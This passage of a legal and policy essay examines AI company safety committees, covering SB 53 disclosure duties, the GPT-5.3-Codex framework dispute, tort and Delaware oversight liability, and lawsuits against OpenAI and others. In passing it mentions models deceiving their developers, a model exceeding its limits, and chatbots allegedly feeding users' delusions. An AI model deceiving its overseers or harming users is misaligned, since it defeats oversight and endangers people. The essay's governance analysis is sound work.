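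The grades measure what companies wrote, not how well they behave. The researchers acknowledge that a careful company with a brief framework could score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. They give the example of xAI, which promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. They also could not tell whether a committee's members were competent. Naver scored 90% largely because of a sentence giving the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, which may work very well or have no real effect in practice.

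### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" cyber capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticizes OpenAI, alleged that the company had broken the new law. According to the group, the framework required such a model to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its developers, and OpenAI had released it without them.

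OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capabilities with the ability to work alone over long periods, though it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that OpenAI had concluded the model lacked this ability based on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

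Both sides had a plausible argument. If OpenAI had always intended its reading, it had only worded its promise badly. But if a company is allowed to resolve an ambiguity in its own favour after building a model, it can weaken a promise without announcing a change, and so avoid publishing the justification that SB 53 requires. The attorney general would have to decide whether to sue.

The episode also shows how a committee's judgment can protect a company when nobody outside can read it. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own staff, so it is not even formally independent. Its opinion may have been sound. Critics compared the framework with the company's published report on the model, but they could not check what the group had been asked, what evidence it had seen or whether any members had disagreed.

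### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in an experiment published in 2005. In it, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in a jar or advised an estimator. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. The advisers could examine it closely. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told some of the estimators about this conflict.

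Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Those with a conflict of interest suggested $20.16 when it was secret and $24.16 when it was disclosed to the estimators. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough, and their average estimate rose from $16.81 to $18.14. Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 and the discount by only about $2.70, so the advisers gained and the estimators became less accurate.

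The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount what they heard, and may also have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Similarly, a safety committee member who owns stock in the company may feel less obliged to guard against its influence once everyone knows about it.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that it helped when the people receiving advice could also punish biased advisers. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. Ismayilov and Potters, however, found in 2013 that disclosure made little difference. Disclosure seems to work best when someone can act on it, as one would expect from Bovens's definition of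 accountability. Requiring safety committee members to sell their shares would probably do more good than requiring them to disclose those shares.

These experiments, however, concern the disclosure of an adviser's interests, not the publication of the advice itself. The estimators in Cain's study knew what their advisers had recommended but could not see the coins well enough to tell whether the recommendation was honest. The public is worse off because it usually doesn't know what a safety committee recommended.

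### Should committees publish votes and dissents?

Besides the risk of helping criminals, the main argument for secrecy is that people speak more freely in private. A committee member may want to ask a basic question about a test, or change her mind during a meeting. If she knows reporters will read every word, she may prepare a speech or keep quiet. At a listed company, a published dissent could also lower the share price, so colleagues would press her not to write one.

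The US Federal Reserve offers some evidence about how publishing a committee's discussions affects its members. In 1993 members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish each transcript about five years after the meeting. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chair after this change. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the transcripts and found that inexperienced members seemed to prepare better for meetings but also to conform more. They concluded that the benefit was somewhat larger than the harm.

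The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee announces each decision immediately, along with the names of any members who voted against it, but publishes its minutes about three weeks later. Ben Bernanke, who now sits on Anthropic's trust, ran the committee under this system for eight years. Unlike a dissent about interest rates, a dissent about AI safety could reveal how to carry out an attack. A safety committee could still disclose its conclusions separately from the evidence behind them, much as the Fed separates its decisions from its minutes.

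Outsiders most need to know how the committee voted, or at least whether it objected, because this would help them tell a strict committee from one that approves nearly everything. A company could start by publishing only the vote count, without naming the dissenters.

A committee's reasons are harder to publish safely. A committee that objected because a model could be tricked into helping with a cyberattack should not explain the trick while the model is on sale. Under SB 53, a developer may remove details from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to a short statement of a committee's advice. Someone outside the company, such as the attorney general,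 would need access to the full version, because otherwise the company could hide an embarrassing objection by calling it a security risk.

A five-year delay, like the Fed's, would be too long for most of these disclosures. A company may replace a model within months, and by the time the public learned that a committee had opposed its release, the executives and committee members might all have left. A company could avoid most of that delay by publishing the outcome at release, and the redacted reasons once it has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in September 2026, the public could have learned whether the SSC had objected to GPT-6.1 Astra without learning how the model exceeded its limits.

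## Does a safety committee protect the company and its directors in court?

If injured people sue the company, a safety committee's approval is only some evidence that the company was careful. Directors sued by shareholders will often defeat the suit if the committee really meets and reviews safety. But in either kind of case, a plaintiff who gets past the early stages can usually demand internal records that the disclosure rules let the company keep private. A written warning that executives ignored could be the most damaging of these.

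### What a committee's approval proves

In California, people and companies are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) restates. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused the injury as a result. A committee's approval bears mainly on whether the company fell short. A jury might be impressed that independent experts had read the test results and seen no reason to wait, but it could still decide that the experts and the company were both careless.

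A court can find a company careless even if it did what most of its industry does. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a court could find that a company's safety committee was careless.

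The committee's approval helps even less against a claim of strict product liability. The plaintiff has to show that the product was defective but doesn't have to show that the company was careless, so a company that took great care can still be liable.

A committee's warning can help the plaintiff a good deal. It may show that the company could have foreseen the harm or should have warned customers about it. It may also support punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows them when the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. To prove conscious disregard, the plaintiff must show that the defendant knew of the danger. That is the hardest part to prove, and a committee's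 memo to the chief executive could be the evidence for it.

In the best-known Californian example, a vehicle hit a Ford Pinto from behind in 1972. The Pinto's fuel tank caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old boy. Ford's crash tests had revealed the tank's weakness, but managers had gone ahead without fixes that would have cost a few dollars per car. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981.

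A company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorized it or approved it afterwards. The members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are directors, so if they knew about a danger and let a release go ahead, their knowledge could count against the company. Because members of an outside advisory board are not directors, a plaintiff would normally need to show that their warning reached an executive.

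A warning from the committee does not prove malice. A committee that does its job might raise twenty concerns about a model, and after an accident the plaintiff's lawyers will pick out the one that came true. An executive who considered that concern, changed something and wrote down the reasons may look careful even though the decision turned out to be wrong, while one who never replied will have more trouble in court.

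Companies can try to keep such warnings out of court by having lawyers commission the review, since the law protects confidential legal advice. That protection does not cover the underlying facts, such as the result of a safety test, and California's courts have declined to create a separate privilege for a company's criticism of itself. A company could also encourage its committee to write less down, but it would have less evidence to show a jury if the committee had done good work.

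### The suits against AI developers

Courts have not yet decided how much a safety committee protects an AI company and its directors. The leading case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

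In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases so the families could share the work of obtaining evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request involved deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still pressing their claims there in December 2026.

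One of the coordinated suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. It also alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to release the model, GPT-4o, quickly, and that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short. If the estate proved the claim about Altman, it would show that an officer knew about the objections, which is what section 3294 requires. The SSC cannot have approved the launch, because OpenAI formed the committee two weeks later, but it could have questioned the model's safety after that.

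A separate suit by Soelberg's own estate names the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors make up the SSC. In April 2026 a federal judge let it proceed alongside the Adams case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled that the two suits were different enough for both to continue, but did not decide whether either estate was right.

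Much of a company's legal exposure depends on whether its chatbot is legally a product. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT was not a product and that the company was not liable for criminals' use of factual information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case against a chatbot company, a judge let claims about defective design go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets this as a ruling that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, argues that the judge left the question open. The parties settled before a court resolved the question.

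In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, which may encourage the families. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, relying on evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the plaintiff regardless of what other people posted there. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). If courts treat chatbots the same way, developers will have to defend their designs, and a committee's approval will be of limited use.

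Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI for a mass shooting in Canada. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had flagged the suspect's account in 2025 but had not told the police. OpenAI has argued that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The flag may prove that someone at OpenAI knew about the account, but that knowledge would make the company liable only if the law required it to act. Similarly, a company that ignored a safety committee's warning would be liable only if it had a legal duty to act on it.

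### States and campaigners ask for outside control

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. He accused them, among other things, of "suppressing internal safety warnings", which gives him an obvious reason to seek any safety committee's records. On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent third parties, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments had an important role in setting safety standards. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

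The SSC would probably not count as an independent third party, because its members run the foundation that controls the company. Florida is in effect asking a judge to impose from outside the kind of check that OpenAI says it already has. The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements, including its account of the Hugging Face breach and Altman's support for slowing the industry down. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". This use of OpenAI's statements will probably make its lawyers more wary of publishing frank accident reports.

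Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by putting residents at risk. Arizona claims that commercial priorities overshadowed essential safety measures (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

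Consumer-protection claims depend largely on what a company told the public. Having a safety committee could therefore hurt a company that advertised the committee as independent but routinely overruled it, because the advertising might be misleading.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the allegation that the companies know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". The nonprofits support this allegation with executives' public remarks, such as Amodei's suggestion of a 25% chance that AI development leads to disastrous outcomes. Because of such remarks, they may not need a leaked committee memo to show that the companies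 knew about the danger, but they may find it harder to persuade a judge that a possible future catastrophe justifies an order now.

### The defence that California dropped

A March 2025 California bill, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, would have given developers a much stronger defence. It would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have raised the certificate as an affirmative defence, which could defeat the claim even if the developer had been careless. Only claims of intentional misconduct would have survived.

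The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that are not their fault. They also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the certificate would have removed legal blame from the developer without shifting it to anyone else.

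By May 2025 legislators had reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators later removed the presumption, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

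SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives developers no defence for using an approved verifier. In a suit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers need not hire a verifier, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make them liable. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers.

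The clause makes the audit relevant whether or not the developer passed it. A plaintiff could use a bad audit to show what the company had learned, just as they could use a committee's warning. A company's own board committee could not be an approved verifier, because SB 813 directs the state to look for organizations free from the control of the companies they assess. The committee's approval has no special status under the law, and judges will treat it like any other evidence.

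### When shareholders sue the directors

Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight usually do so on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. They argue that the directors' failure cost the company money, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people its product hurt.

The modern law began with Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors and then settled. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved the settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about serious problems reaches them. But he set a very high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" (quoted in Mondaq). Under the settlement, the shareholders received no money, and the company agreed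 to create a board committee on compliance and ethics.

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that shareholders can win by showing either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors had set up a reasonable system, so the shareholders lost even though the system had not prevented the reporting failures.

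*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of an utter failure of oversight. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but board minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no committee for it, no schedule for reviewing it and no rule about when managers had to report a problem. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case go ahead, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Model safety is at least as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell.

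Boeing's shareholders made the same argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Their complaint said that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the board treated the first crash mostly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the shareholders pursue claims that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and had ignored the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing, which had already set up a safety committee by then, also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

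A committee like Anthropic's or the SSC makes it hard to argue that the directors had no system. But it also produces evidence for the second kind of claim, that they ignored warnings. The directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, received regular, detailed reports on the trial of their most important drug. Shareholders alleged that those reports showed managers breaking the trial's rules for counting successes, and in 2019 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead. Vaguer reports would have given the directors a better defence against the charge of ignoring them.

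The 2022 decision in *SolarWinds* was more favorable to directors. Hackers had used the company's software to get into its customers' systems. Two board committees shared responsibility for cybersecurity, but neither reported to the full board about it in the roughly two years before the attack. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith. He also noted that the directors had not let the company break the law, and he doubted that an oversight claim could succeed based on business risk alone.

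Few laws used to constrain AI developers. Lawyers writing in Mondaq observe that, without clear rules, directors also lack a baseline for judging whether they have done enough. SB 53 has partly changed this for the largest developers, which must now follow the frameworks they publish. Directors who knowingly let a company violate its framework would be letting it break the law, which Delaware courts treat as bad faith.

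Shareholders must also show, before their case can proceed, that asking the board to sue would be futile, because the right to sue on the company's behalf normally belongs to the board. They usually do this by showing that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or are too close to someone who does. Anthropic has seven directors, so the shareholders would need four. If a warning had reached only Dario Amodei and the two members of the safety and risk committee, and none of them had acted on it, the shareholders would have three. A court might add Daniela Amodei, who would be unlikely to decide impartially whether to sue her brother. Without that family tie, the suit would probably fail, so a committee that doesn't pass on warnings can protect the rest of the board.

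### Reliance, exculpation and insurance

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers reliance on outside experts if the directors reasonably believed the subject was within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

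If Anthropic's safety and risk committee told the other directors that a model was safe, the law would normally protect them for relying on that advice. They would lose this protection if they knew that executives had hidden a test from the committee, or if they never read its report. Thompson's standard for when an official has a good excuse is similar, though somewhat stricter than the courts'.

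Because the SSC belongs to the Foundation, a director of OpenAI Group PBC who relied on it might have to argue under Section 141(e) that its members were experts chosen with care on the company's behalf. That argument would be easier to make about Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano than about members who know little about machine learning. Section 141(e) protects only directors, so a chief executive sued over his decisions as an officer would need another argument.

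Exculpation removes most of the remaining risk for directors. Under section 102(b)(7), a company's charter can free them from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Nearly all large Delaware companies have such a clause. Shareholders try to prove bad faith mainly because, under these clauses, a claim of mere carelessness would win no damages from directors.

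Executives get less protection than directors. Since 2022, Delaware law has allowed charters to exculpate senior officers, but not in suits on the company's behalf. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have their own duty of oversight. A chief executive who recklessly overrode a committee could therefore be liable to the company even if the outside directors were not. Exculpation covers only claims by the company and its shareholders, so it doesn't protect against suits by injured customers or state attorneys general.

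Directors rarely pay out of their own pockets, even when a suit succeeds. In a 2006 study, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases over about 25 years in which outside directors of listed US companies had done so. Insurers or the company usually paid, as they did at Boeing. The prospect of an oversight claim may still make directors careful, because the suits last for years and can embarrass them badly, but the threat is much weaker than the size of the settlements suggests.

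### Which records can shareholders see?

Shareholders need evidence before they can sue, and in March 2025 Delaware made it harder to get. Before then, judges could order a company to hand over executives' emails if its formal records were not enough. Boeing gave its shareholders hundreds of thousands of pages before they filed their complaint. Now shareholders can normally inspect only a fixed list of formal documents. They must describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail, and a judge can order more only in narrow circumstances, for instance if the company has no minutes.

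The list includes the minutes of board committees and the materials the committees received in connection with their decisions, so a safety committee's records are among the few documents about a release that shareholders can still obtain before suing. Shareholders would probably find an objection that the committee recorded, but probably not one that an engineer made only in an email to the chief executive.

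This gives companies a reason to keep committee minutes short, but short minutes carry a risk too. In *Marchand*, the court inferred that the board had not discussed food safety because the minutes did not mention it. A committee that spent four hours on a dangerous model but recorded only that it had "received an update" might struggle to prove that it had done more.

### Who can enforce the public benefit duty?

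Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the interests of other people, but those people cannot sue if the directors neglect that duty. Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made this duty much easier to enforce. A modest pension fund or a few wealthy individuals who cared about safety could now bring a case. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not bring one alone, because it holds a single share with no economic value. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need 2% of its shares to sue, which would be worth about $15 billion if the Foundation's 26% stake is worth close to $200 billion. The Foundation easily passes that threshold, but most of its directors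 would be suing themselves.

Winning would be harder than getting into court. The law treats directors as having met the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. A committee helps show that they were informed. If directors without a conflict of interest fail to strike a proper balance, the law does not treat this as bad faith unless the charter says otherwise, so an exculpation clause would normally spare them from damages. A judge could still order the company to change course.

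An OpenAI shareholder might argue that breaking the company's mission-only rule for safety questions violates its charter as well as the duty to balance. Delaware courts have not settled whether the 2% threshold would apply to that claim. For now, the attorneys general of California and Delaware are the most likely to enforce the rule.

### A committee warns and the company goes ahead

In a hypothetical case, a listed developer is based in California and incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. Its safety committee consists of two outside directors. Before a launch, the committee warns the chief executive in writing that a new model can help amateurs break into hospital networks, and asks for six more weeks of testing. The chief executive launches on schedule. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital, a patient dies, and the company's share price halves.

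The patient's family sues the company. The company answers, as OpenAI has in Florida, that its chatbot is not a product and that the criminal is to blame. If the court agrees, the family may lose before the court considers the committee's letter. If the court disagrees, the letter shows that the company foresaw this crime, which makes it much harder to blame the criminal alone. The letter also supports punitive damages because the chief executive, who is an officer, had read it. His best hope is to show that he took the warning seriously, perhaps by adding a safeguard he reasonably thought would work. The family could also sue him personally, and neither exculpation nor an audit under SB 813 would block that claim.

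If the shareholders sue the directors, they cannot say that the board had no oversight system, because the committee met, studied the model and raised the right concern. The outcome then depends on what the other directors knew. If the chief executive told them that the committee was satisfied, they could rely on him in good faith, and he would be the one at legal risk. If they read the letter and never discussed it, they would be in real danger of losing. If they discussed it and decided that the risk was acceptable, a court would probably consider that a bad decision rather than bad faith.

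That could change if the company's published framework had promised not to release any model without the committee's consent. The launch would then violate SB 53, and directors who knew this could not defend the launch as a business decision. SB 53 permits vague frameworks, which here would protect directors as well as the company.

The table below shows how different conduct by the committee would affect each suit.

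| What the committee did | The family's suit against the company | The shareholders' oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there was no committee | The company has no approval to cite; the family must prove knowledge in another way | Strong if the board had no other system for overseeing safety |
| Approved the model after seeing every test | Some evidence of care, but of little use against strict product liability | Very weak |
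| Approved it after executives hid a test | The approval is worth little, and the hidden test may prove knowledge | Weak against directors who were deceived, stronger against the executives |
| Warned, and executives went ahead | The warning helps prove knowledge and may support punitive damages | Depends on what the other directors knew and whether the launch broke the law |

The same events would have different consequences at OpenAI. If the SSC had ordered a halt and the company had launched anyway, OpenAI would have broken its agreement with California, and the attorney general could go to court before anyone was hurt. The company's shareholders, however, might not be able to inspect the SSC's minutes, because those belong to the Foundation rather than the company. An injured family would have a better chance of seeing them, since it could name the Foundation as a defendant, as Soelberg's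 estate has done.

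## Can the committee's own members be held liable?

An injured family could sue a safety committee's members as well as the company, but the claim against the members would usually fail. Members owe most of their legal duties to the foundation, trust or company they serve, so few outsiders can sue them for doing the job badly. Members are most likely to be held liable if they know about a specific danger, have the power to stop it and do nothing.

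### Directors of a charity

SSC members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware charity. They owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court added that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. An SSC member could breach the duty of care by approving a dangerous model without reading the test results, and would breach the duty of loyalty by approving it to protect the value of his own shares.

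The law leaves it mainly to the attorney general to hold the directors to OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity. The mission doesn't give everyone the right to sue. If it did, the directors could face billions of potential plaintiffs, many of them with opposite complaints. The attorney general can ask a judge to order the directors to act, to remove them, or to make them repay what their misconduct cost the charity. Any money would go to the Foundation, not to people hurt by a model.

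State charity regulators have few staff. In a 2016 survey, Cindy Lott and colleagues counted about 355 full-time positions nationwide. California and Delaware watch OpenAI far more closely than they watch an ordinary charity because of their 2025 agreements with the company, but their attorneys general still have to choose which cases to bring.

A dissenting director may also be able to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to turn the college into a conventional medical school. A Delaware court would not have to follow that decision, but an outvoted SSC member could cite it.

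Delaware allows a charity's charter to exempt directors from liability for carelessness, much as it does for companies. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also shields a charity's volunteers from outsiders' claims of ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence or recklessness. The Act covers only people who receive no more than $500 a year apart from expenses, so any SSC member who draws a normal director's fee would not be protected.

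### Trustees without beneficiaries

Only Anthropic and its larger long-term stockholders can sue the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust has no beneficiaries who could. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A stockholder could therefore accuse them of neglecting either one. But those with the right to sue have more money at stake in a delayed launch than in a reckless one, so the threat of a lawsuit is more likely to discourage trustees from intervening than to make them vigilant.

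Delaware also lets a trust agreement protect trustees much more than a charter can protect directors. Under section 3303 of the state's trust law, the agreement can excuse everything except "wilful misconduct", which the statute defines as intentional wrongdoing, meaning conduct that is malicious or designed to defraud someone or gain an unconscionable advantage, so even recklessness can be excused. If the agreement gave the trustees this full protection and they left alarming test results unread for a year out of laziness, they would owe no damages to the company or its stockholders, while Anthropic's directors could lose an oversight claim for doing the same thing.

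Outsiders could not check the trust agreement until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed it with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as one of 33 exhibits. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) had noted that the agreement was not public and that the trust had no obligation to make public filings about it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* report, still called the trust opaque on 22 October.

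Public descriptions of the trust focus much more on the trustees' independence than on their legal protection. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls them "financially disinterested" and does not mention their liability. Morley and his co-authors, who helped draft the trust, don't mention an exculpation clause in their account of it. Rijo's list of exhibits also includes a contract on indemnification, which is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and damages. Companies usually sign such contracts with directors and officers, and the list does not show whether this one covers trustees.

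The trust agreement published by Meta's Oversight Board (2026) has a separate clause on the liability of those who act on someone else's direction or consent. This issue matters for any trust in which some people make decisions and others carry them out.

### Advisers and their contracts

Members of an advisory board are normally neither directors nor trustees, so their duties to the company are roughly those in their contract. A typical contract requires them to keep secrets, disclose conflicts of interest and attend a few meetings a year. It may also state that they are independent contractors with no power to bind the company. If they neglect the work, the company can stop paying them or, in theory, sue, but a company that wanted a docile board has no reason to do either.

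Claims against advisers by people who never signed the contract depend on tort law, the general law of wrongful injury. The contract does not settle what advisers owe those people, and neither does a charter or a trust agreement.

### When a reviewer owes a duty to strangers

American courts often start from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It covers someone who undertakes a service for another, paid or unpaid, that he should recognize as necessary to protect third parties. If he performs it carelessly and a third party suffers physical harm, he can be liable in any of these situations:

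- His carelessness increased the risk.
- He had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim.
- The harm happened because the other person or the victim relied on him.

Reviewing a model for dangers looks like the kind of service section 324A covers, but each of the situations that create liability is hard to prove against a safety committee. A careless approval usually leaves the public no worse off than if there had been no committee, and the committee adds to the company's own testing without taking it over. Reliance is easier to prove. Suppose executives cancelled an outside test of a model's hacking skills because the committee was going to examine the same risk, and the committee barely looked. If someone then used the model in an attack that killed a hospital patient, the patient's family would have a plausible claim. A bank that lost only money in the attack would not,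 because section 324A requires physical harm.

Two cases suggest how closely a reviewer has to be involved to be liable. In *Muniz v. National Can* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to hold a parent company liable for the lead poisoning of a worker at its subsidiary. The parent had issued general safety guidelines but left local managers in charge. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for the implants' maker. The California Supreme Court found that this research was too remote from the implants for Dow Chemical to owe the women a duty. The SSC reviews particular models shortly before release and can stop them, so it is much closer to any harm than either defendant was.

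Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's operations, and they could cite its original statement that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. But Anthropic has since described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust advises leadership on major decisions involving AI risks. A plaintiff would quote both descriptions to show that the trustees had taken on a safety role.

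### A seal of approval and a blood transfusion

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes and blamed their soles. The shoes had carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and the magazine's publisher, Hearst, told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. A trial judge dismissed her claim against Hearst, but an appeals court revived it. The court held that Hearst had to take ordinary care before granting its seal, because it had presented itself as an independent judge with superior knowledge and had done so to profit from more valuable advertising pages. The court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless, and it refused to treat the publisher as if it had made or sold the shoes.

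A safety committee would come close to Hearst's position if it let a company advertise a chatbot as "approved by our independent safety board". But the SSC keeps its advice confidential, so a customer would struggle to show that she had relied on it. A patient in a hospital that criminals attacked using the model would struggle even more, because she may never have heard of the model. Secrecy therefore gives committee members some protection from legal liability, as well as from public criticism.

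The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, before there was a direct test for the virus. Blood banks could have screened donors with a hepatitis test, because many people with HIV would also have tested positive on it. The association, a private nonprofit that set standards for blood banks and inspected them, had advised against requiring the test. A jury found the association negligent and 30% responsible.

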